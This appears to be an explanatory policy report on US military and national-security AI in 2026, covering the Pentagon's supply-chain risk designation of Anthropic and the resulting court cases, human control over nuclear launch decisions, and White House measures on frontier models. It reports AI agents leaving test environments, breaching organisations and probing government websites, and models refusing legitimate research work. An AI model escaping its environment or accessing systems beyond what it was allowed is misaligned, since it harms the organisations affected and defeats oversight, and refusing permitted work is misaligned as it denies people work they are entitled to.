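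It is less clear what the other three companies accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was criticising a rival's contract, so his description is weak evidence of what the safeguards do. Google and OpenAI both supply models to GenAI.mil, the platform for which the Pentagon demanded the "any lawful use" term from Anthropic, so both have probably accepted it there. The only evidence about xAI is Hegseth's general remark. A company could accept the term and still keep technical safeguards, so its presence is a poor guide to how much protection a contract contains.

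### The break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert sensitive systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

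The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this ban. Civilian agencies quickly complied with Trump's order. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it.

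Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box" from a hostile company. He wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms and spoke to the press. Pentagon rules call for the intelligence under secretary to assess such risks, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it himself. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

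That email is hard to reconcile with believing that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage. It fits better with a negotiator using the designation as pressure, or with officials disagreeing among themselves. In either case, the Pentagon was willing to give up a model it admired, and pay to remove it from its systems, to establish that suppliers do not set conditions. Its willingness to make that sacrifice is strong evidence of how much its leaders value control over suppliers.

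### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, one in a district court in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The San Francisco judge, Lin, temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals judges declined to suspend the designation in their case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk" of financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war.

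| | San Francisco district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

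Lin found that the Pentagon had no basis for suspecting sabotage. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other black-box model, and it based its argument on a lack of "trust" instead. She ruled that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Katsas and Rao, needed less proof because the 2018 law defines risk more broadly. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. The two judges accepted that a model that refused to cooperate during an operation could lead to deaths. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law also requires malicious intent. The majority did not say that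 Lin had misread the statute she applied, so both rulings could be correct.

The rulings differ more sharply over the facts. The majority cited evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. Lin had examined what appear to be the same two episodes. She found that the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve them. In the second episode, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company did not object. The episodes show that a model can refuse legitimate work, but they are weak evidence that Claude Gov would do so in battle.

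Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had also abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, which is true of every developer that sells the Pentagon a model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed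 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the court will agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number to base a forecast on.

In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the broader measures. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* advises contractors that they need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Air Force ordered its contractors to remove the products, then reversed the order.

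### The model the government kept

The government kept working with Anthropic on its cyber-focused model, Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials before making the model available outside the company in April 2026, and later gave government partners access. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was telling a court at the time that Anthropic was a danger to the department's systems.

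Michael has defended the distinction. In May he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reposted and summarised CNBC's coverage. On 20 November he repeated on CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses. The restrictions he described are broader than the two limits Lin found had remained in dispute. He may have meant the commercial terms, which contain more restrictions.

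Lin took the talks about Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that an agency may tolerate a doubtful supplier when no one else offers the same capability, and that a tool for finding network flaws is easier to keep separate from combat than a targeting system. That answer is reasonable, but it implies that the exclusion did not depend on how dangerous a model was. Mythos was the Anthropic model whose misuse most worried the White House, and it stayed in government use while officials removed more ordinary versions of Claude because of the company's terms.

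### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about legitimacy. Voters elect the president, Congress makes the laws, and courts can enforce them, but nobody elected Amodei. A vendor also sees little of an operation and may misjudge it. If eight suppliers each set their own limits, a commander would have to remember which model could do which task. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time for permission to exceed a limit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but offering case-by-case exceptions could still give it such a role in practice.

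According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in the forbidden uses, mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". It still refused to promise this in writing. One possible reason is that a promise would let the company argue over what the words mean, and even a department that intends to obey the law may not want a supplier also judging its conduct.

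But a contract that allows any lawful use permits more whenever the rules loosen. If the Pentagon relaxed Directive 3000.09, its own policy on autonomous weapons, a supplier with such a contract would have to accept the change or leave.

Anthropic's best argument is that it trained and tested Claude, so it knows more than a buyer about how the model fails. A crane maker can set load limits without taking control of the building site. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the proposed limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not a comment on the Pentagon's expertise. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

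This argument works better for the limit on autonomous weapons than for the limit on surveillance. Whether Claude can pick targets reliably is mostly a question about the product, so the developer's evidence should carry great weight. Legislators should mostly decide how far the state may monitor its citizens. Anthropic did have a technical worry about collecting too much, but it also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A contract could treat the two limits differently, for example by barring autonomous lethal use only until a model passes a realistic test that both sides have agreed on.

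The legitimacy argument also does not justify everything the Pentagon did. As Lin wrote, the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. It could have preserved the government's authority over military decisions by declining to buy Claude, without applying a label that threatened Anthropic's other business.

### What each side argued about risk

The public quarrel was often described as one about AI safety, but "safety" covered several concerns.

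| Concern | The Pentagon's argument | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Control over suppliers | No vendor may hold a veto over operations or be able to interfere with a model | It cannot change or disable a delivered model, and will help with a handover |
| Civil liberties | Mass surveillance is already illegal | The law was not written for what AI makes possible |
| Reliability | A model that refuses work in battle could cost lives | Claude makes too many mistakes to run lethal weapons alone |
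| Loss of control | Not argued; judges raised unpredictability | Not argued as a reason for either limit |

Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons is relevant to catastrophic risk because a machine that attacks the wrong target without a person checking could start or widen a war. But the company defended the limit on grounds of reliability, pointing to the risk of mistakes. It also gave the court evidence that models can depart from their trainers' goals, especially when they work as agents with little supervision. This is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, although Anthropic presented it as background.

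Anthropic's policy also allowed offensive cyber operations, the same field as that summer's attack on Hugging Face. The Pentagon could have accepted both limits and still run Claude as an autonomous agent against foreign networks. Most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey would have banned autonomous cyber operations.

The government's side came closest to discussing catastrophic risk at the D.C. Circuit hearing in May. Katsas said there was still a "concern that the model is still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were worried that Claude would do less than the military asked, which differs from loss of control, where it would take actions nobody had asked for. A refusal can be deadly in combat, but an operator can usually turn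 to another tool.

The black-box argument also fails to justify singling out Anthropic. If unpredictability makes a model unsafe for military systems, then OpenAI's and Google's models are unsafe too, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than others of its kind. A department that had drawn this conclusion would have tightened its tests for every supplier, but the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and kept buying from the rest. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump has since cited Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI in support of the Pentagon. Those warnings are about the technology in general, so they give no reason to prefer one developer's model to another's.

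### The pattern-of-conduct clause

In June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. NSPM-11 orders the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the order's policies. The order also covers subcontractors. Agencies can end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as having failed, or for convenience, which does not. An agency head who grants a temporary exception must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

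Crowell & Moring read the clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Officials will probably apply it that way, but the wording is broader, because the policies it refers to also require AI to be controllable and forbid unlawful surveillance. A company that kept supplying models it could not control would also show a pattern contrary to policy, and one that warned about such a model could say it was helping the agency comply. The memorandum does not specify which policy takes priority when a supplier objects to a use because its model isn't controllable enough. Agency heads decide, and they are under orders to adopt frontier models quickly.

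The clause therefore makes it riskier for a supplier to raise a safety objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier finds a flaw with a 2% chance of causing a serious accident. If it insists on a limit until it fixes the flaw, it has a 10% chance of losing $200 million in business, an expected cost of $20 million. If it stays silent and the accident happens, there is a 50% chance that investigators trace it to the flaw and the supplier pays a $500 million penalty. The expected cost of silence is $5 million, so the supplier does better financially by staying silent, even if the accident would do the public far more harm.

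Several things weaken this incentive. One objection is not a pattern, and the memorandum does not penalise a supplier for reporting a fault privately without asking for a limit. Staff and other customers may also punish a company that hides a flaw. But a private report leaves the decision entirely to the agency, which may be unable to measure the model's abilities itself and so needs its suppliers to be frank.

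Suppliers might also train a model to refuse a dangerous use without saying much about it. That would be worse for everyone than a contract clause that states the limit openly, because the operator would discover the limit only when the model refused. The Pentagon would also have better reason to distrust such a supplier than it had to distrust Anthropic, whose limits were written in its contract.

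The threat's effect depends on the size of the company. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 of its business customers had asked about the consequences of being associated with the company. Anthropic still went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to CNBC, with the exclusion in force. A start-up that sells mainly to the armed forces could not survive the same treatment.

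## Why nuclear launch decisions are kept with humans

Although the Pentagon excluded a supplier for insisting on limits to military AI, the American government requires that a person make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and few officials dispute this limit. It is the clearest case of a government restricting AI deployment because it fears catastrophe. But the limit applies mainly to the final steps of nuclear command, and AI is entering the earlier steps, through which the president learns whether an attack is under way.

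### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network of sensors, people and equipment through which a president learns of an attack and orders a response. If an enemy fired missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their engines and radars would later track them in flight. Officers would judge whether the signals meant a real attack. Advisers would then brief the president and present options, most of them prepared in advance. If the president authorised a launch, crews would check that the order was genuine and release the weapons. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so the president might have only a few minutes to decide.

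In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Reiner and Shanahan write that launch decisions remain "walled off" from AI by policy, even as AI spreads through sensing, warning and decision support. They don't name any systems, and governments keep most details of nuclear command secret, so outsiders can't tell whether AI already helps judge missile warnings or only does more routine work, such as sorting satellite images.

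### The commitment in four texts

The Biden administration made the broadest version of the commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. As quoted in Slashdot's *Nuke-launching AI would be illegal under proposed US law*, the review promised to keep a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning and decision support. The promise still allows AI in those steps, because a person can be in the loop and still depend on what a machine reports.

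On 16 November 2024, Biden met President Xi Jinping of China in Lima. According to the White House's account, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was political, covered only that decision, and gave neither country a way to check that the other was complying.

Congress passed its own version the following month, in section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025. According to the entry *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act* in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the section makes it American policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter how crews validate orders. It also preserves the principle that a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". The section's title begins "Sense of Congress", which usually introduces an opinion,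 not an enforceable duty. But the section is part of a statute, so Trump could not rescind it in June 2026 when he ended Biden's framework and its ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions.

| Text | What it reserves for people | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | A part in informing, making and carrying out the decision | Policy that a later administration can replace |
| Biden–Xi statement (November 2024) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
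| Defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Actions needed to carry out the decision | Law, worded as a statement of policy |
| Senate committee's bill (June 2026) | The decision to launch or detonate | A prohibition, if enacted |

The Senate committee's bill has the firmest wording, but it covers less of nuclear command than the posture review did. A ban on machines deciding to launch is easy to write into law, but specifying how much an officer may rely on software that interprets radar data is harder, and none of the four texts does so.

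### The Senate's ban and what it leaves out

Legislators from both parties had already tried in 2023 to pass a binding law that would forbid the government to spend money on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control", as AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) records. The Senate version never left committee and lapsed in January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023).

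Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, revived the idea in March 2026 with the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Although the bill opens by declaring that the United States "must aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces, it bars the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Slotkin's office, argues that some decisions are too consequential for machines, whatever the merits of AI.

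The Senate Armed Services Committee included a similar ban in its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues date the committee's approval to July, but Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that members finished work on the bill on 10 June. The draft prohibits using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". For other lethal force, it forbids these technologies only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

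The committee left out a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June. Targeting matters because a president in a crisis chooses among options that planners have already drawn up. If AI chose the targets in those options, it would help determine how many people died, even though a human gave the order. The committee may have left out the ban because planners already use computers to match weapons to targets, and a broad ban might prohibit software they depend on.

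Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also includes a less drastic measure, which classes AI for nuclear target selection as "high-consequence". An under secretary or more senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, documented how it can fail and prepared a fallback. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions nuclear command, control and communications in general, so the Pentagon could apply the same checks to warning systems.

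The committee's ban had not become law by the end of November 2026. The Senate failed to open debate on the bill on 14 July, when Democrats objected to its cost and to Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own bill eight days later. Liang describes the House committee's draft as less specific about autonomy and more deferential to the Pentagon. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reports that leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint text after Thanksgiving. They could keep the ban, weaken it or drop it, and if Congress passes nothing before the new session in January, its supporters will have to start again.

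The draft bill that contains the ban also authorises the development of two new shorter-range nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026), so the ban does not reflect a wider reluctance about nuclear weapons. The committee passed the bill by 18 votes to 9. Gillibrand and Slotkin, who had both proposed limits on nuclear uses of AI, voted against it. The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it doesn't show how many senators support the ban.

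### What practitioners think

Almost all the national security practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed agree with the principle behind the ban. Of the respondents, 96% would reserve any decision to use nuclear weapons for humans, and 89% said AI should not control nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) autonomously. These majorities are so large that they would probably hold in a more representative sample.

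They agreed less about giving AI a supporting role. A smaller group of 42 people, mostly specialists in defence or in nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, answered detailed questions on nuclear weapons. Half of them (21 people) found integrating current or near-term AI into NC3 concerning, including 12 who thought the risks clearly outweighed the benefits. The other half of this cautious group did not object, with 12 neutral or holding mixed views and nine positive. The group had some trust in AI for protective tasks but very little for command authority.

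Their worries centre on the steps where AI can be used. When they ranked the risks, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share included automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) when time is short. They most feared an accidental war started by a false warning or a misreading during a crisis. Many also saw benefits, above all in monitoring compliance with arms control agreements. Almost none thought the US government was prepared to manage AI in nuclear systems.

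### A human decision based on a machine's warning

A ban on machine launch decisions doesn't protect against a false alarm if the president making the decision has no way to question the warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed one. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

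Petrov could doubt the satellites because he had separate evidence to compare with them. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into one confident assessment could hide the disagreement that made him suspicious, although a well-designed system would draw attention to it. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 by going back to the original intelligence, but a president with a few minutes to respond would not have time for such a review. One survey respondent wrote that operators "have no reliable way to independently confirm" an AI-generated input under that pressure. Several respondents would trust systems that follow fixed, traceable rules but not generative models, whose outputs would all need to be checked.

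AI could still make the system safer by recognising false alarms sooner, which would give leaders more time, but that depends on how people respond to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that today's equipment produced 1,000 serious false alarms over a very long period and people wrongly acted on one in 1,000, causing one mistaken launch. AI that reduced the false alarms to 100 would make a mistaken launch ten times less likely if people stayed just as sceptical. But people who rarely see a false alarm may trust the next warning more. If they acted on one in 50, there would be two mistaken launches, and the more accurate system would be more dangerous.

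Nobody can measure these rates well. No country has data from a real nuclear missile attack to train or test a warning system on, and an exercise can't fully reproduce the fear leaders would feel. Reiner and Shanahan say the Pentagon learned from its early military AI that algorithms fail where data are worst, testing falls short and stakes are highest. All three conditions apply to nuclear warning. A rule that addressed the problem would require evidence from a source independent of the AI before anyone recommended a launch.

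### Why caution took hold here

Fear of AI only partly explains why launch decisions stay with humans. American presidents have controlled the use of nuclear weapons since long before modern AI, and no president has an obvious reason to hand that power to a machine. Slotkin's office likewise says the decision should belong solely to the commander in chief. The ban names a catastrophic hazard and directly addresses one form of it, but it requires the armed forces to give up very little, so it is weak evidence that officials would accept a limit that required a larger sacrifice elsewhere.

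The United States would gain little militarily from automating a launch because its submarines could probably survive a surprise attack and retaliate later. A country with fewer weapons might expect to gain more. The Soviet Union, which feared losing its leaders in a first strike, built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders after their deaths, though the process still included a human crew. Some of the survey's respondents worry that a weaker state will build an AI version of such a system and that it will malfunction.

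Most other military uses of AI offer greater benefits than automating nuclear launch decisions would. Autonomous drones can keep fighting when an enemy jams their radio links, and cyber defences may have to react faster than a person can. Governments are therefore more reluctant to limit these uses. According to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*, a newsletter digest of press reports, talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" rules by 2028 but no commitment to negotiate a binding treaty, which the United States and Russia had opposed.

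Officials also had decades of experience with nuclear danger before they had to consider AI. They know what a nuclear weapon does, and the false alarms are well documented. In November 1979, a training scenario on an American warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced more false warnings. The comparable record for AI agents is short, and much of it comes from the companies that build them. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI, and the House bill includes a similar reporting programme. Either could give officials a shared record of what goes wrong if staff report their own mistakes.

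The nuclear rule is also easy to state, and a launch is a rare and distinct event. Most other uses lack such a clear line. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons for years, but Liang notes that the phrase has never been clearly defined. The Senate draft tries to define it by requiring that operators can supervise a system and shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it chose its targets. The House committee would extend the Pentagon's autonomy rules to AI that helps plan missions, which one analyst called a "big change", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. But if an officer asks a chatbot for a summary, then for options and then for a recommendation, it isn't obvious at what point the chatbot is being used for planning.

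The closest match to the nuclear case is a ban, supported by 70% of the survey's respondents, on AI starting military action that could lead to war between states. War is a familiar hazard, and the rule is easy to state. The ban would be harder to apply to defensive systems that fire within seconds, because a mistaken shot could start the conflict. An AI agent that defends military networks meets almost none of the conditions. The damage it could do is unfamiliar, it is used because it is fast, and there is no agreement on which of its thousands of daily actions a person should have to approve.

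## US rules for AI developers before and after the incidents of 2026

Much of the evidence about runaway AI agents arrived in one summer, whereas officials had decades to learn from false nuclear alarms. Between April and September 2026, the White House learned that an Anthropic model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and that agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of real organisations. President Trump responded with an executive order, an accord signed by six companies and a task force. The texts of these measures describe dangers that match the evidence fairly closely, but none gives developers a new duty that the government could enforce.

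### The rules at the start of the year

In January 2026 no federal law set safety rules for frontier models. Trump had revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 a year earlier, which ended the requirement that developers of the most capable models report their training plans and test results. Federal testing continued through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but only with the companies' consent.

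California and New York had gone further by passing laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Trump treated the growing number of state laws as an obstacle, and in December 2025 he signed an order to protect AI companies from what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime".

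An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed the courts or Congress to act. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. That case concerns biased decisions about individuals, so a ruling for xAI would leave California's safety rules standing unless the court's reasoning was broad enough to cover them. By early June, according to Pillsbury, members of both parties had released a draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws.

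There is a sensible case for a single national standard, since a developer sells the same model in every state and only the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. But the administration had no binding federal standard to replace the state laws. If it had succeeded in overriding all of them that winter, developers would have had few, and perhaps no, enforceable rules about catastrophic risk.

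### How evidence reaches the White House

CAISI is the civilian body best placed to tell the White House what a new model can do. The AI Action Plan recommended that CAISI test frontier models for catastrophic hazards. In the spring of 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the newsletter Superintelligence. Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute on the same day, which the newsletter describes as deliberately broader than the US one.

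No law requires a company to sign such an agreement, and the agreement does not let CAISI or the Commerce Department block a release after a bad test result. If CAISI's testers found that a model gave dangerous help with a pathogen, they could tell their superiors in the department and the developer, who might fix the fault or delay the launch. The Pentagon could also start using the model, since CAISI has no formal role in that decision.

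CAISI's budget of $10 million a year limits how much it can find out. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, an invented but plausible figure, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI's staff report informally to a White House office, so they might be able to pass on a warning quickly, but CAISI no longer publishes its research, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have sent any warnings.

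Developers also report to the White House directly. Anthropic gave officials early notice of its Mythos model, but reports of agents breaking out have often come late. Officials therefore depend on companies' cooperation for both CAISI's tests and direct reports.

### What became known, and what the executive did

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the discussion in Washington because it made one danger concrete. The worry was mainly that people might misuse the model. *What Trump's Frontier Models EO & AI National Security Memo Mean* (DeCesare, 2026) recounts that Anthropic limited access to Mythos through a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing it widely.

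The incidents that companies disclosed from July onwards were different because agents acted on systems nobody had authorised them to touch. OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites. None of these incidents approached a catastrophe. Anthropic's cases are closer to accidents because it had set up its tests wrongly, while the attack on Hugging Face is closer to loss of control.

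| Date in 2026 | What became known | What the executive did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos can find software weaknesses unusually well | Officials receive briefings from Anthropic |
| 21 May | | Trump postpones signing an order on frontier models |
| 2 June | | Trump signs a narrower order, number 14409 |
| July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face; Anthropic's models breached three organisations | |
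| August | | The White House completes its voluntary testing framework but does not publish it |
| September | More breaches; OpenAI's agents had probed government websites | Trump calls fears about AI a hoax and rejects guardrails |
| 29 September | | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord; he orders agencies to say "Super Intelligence" |
| 30 September | | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry |
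| 4 October | | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force |
| 5 November | | The Justice Department announces its own task force |

Some of Anthropic's breaches took place before Trump signed the June order, but the company disclosed them almost two months after the signing. The order's drafters had evidence about what a malicious person could do with a frontier model, but little about agents breaking into systems on their own.

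### The June order

Trump had planned to sign an executive order in response to Mythos on 21 May, within two months of the model's limited release. He called off the ceremony and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Earlier drafts had asked developers for 90 days of early access to their models. The order he signed on 2 June asks for 30 days (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

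The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model.

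The order calls for consulting the commerce secretary through the National Institute of Standards and Technology and does not name CAISI. There is a good reason to give the NSA the lead, since it knows far more about cyberattacks than a small civilian office could. But the NSA is also part of the Pentagon and had reportedly begun deploying Mythos itself. An agency that wants to use a model may find it harder to judge that model unfavorably, and the NSA will make its judgment in secret.

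A larger gap is that the threshold measures only cyber capability. A model that is mediocre at hacking could fall below it even if the model is prone to leaving its test environment or is dangerous because of what it knows about biology. A test of hacking skill also does not show what an agent tends to do when nobody has told it to attack, which is the question the July incidents raised.

The order has more practical effect on the government's own systems. It gave the Pentagon and the bodies responsible for other government networks 30 days to prioritise cyber defence. It also directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI tools for defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The government thus responded to concern about a powerful model by helping more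 organisations obtain such models. This is defensible if defenders use them to repair weaknesses before attackers find them. But wider access also creates more opportunities for an agent to misbehave, and the order does not require any of these organisations to test for that.

CISA can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and according to DeCesare, its acting director was preparing one in June on securing large language models and other AI systems. It would be one of the few binding measures to come out of the year's events, but it would not apply to the companies that make the models.

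Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main federal law on computer crime generally requires that someone meant to gain access. Prosecutors could readily use it against a criminal who sends an agent to steal data, but would struggle to use it against a developer whose agent escaped during a test.

The voluntary framework was due by 1 August, according to an alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins (Rubin, Gass et al., 2026). Companies may have seen the finished version, but the White House has not published it, so the public cannot check whether its drafters used what they had learned in July. Industry groups welcomed the order because it was voluntary, and OpenAI also supported it, which suggests that they expected to give up little.

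### The White House Accord

Trump's public statements in September suggested that new rules were unlikely. He called fears about AI a hoax, and Axios reported by the middle of the month that he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Two weeks later he signed a safety accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the one-page accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one can enforce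 it in court.

One clause responds directly to the summer's incidents by calling on companies to ensure that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. Neither the June order nor NSPM-11 calls on developers to do this. Someone in the White House or at the companies had evidently recognized that the danger no longer came only from criminals and hostile states.

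The accord is vague about how to tell whether a company has complied. It names no common auditor and no single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves the signatories to agree on standards among themselves. A company could say it had kept its promise after hiring an auditor who read its safety policies and interviewed its managers but never tried to make an agent break out. Companies have a reason to prefer this kind of audit, because running the agents for weeks under realistic conditions costs more and might delay a release.

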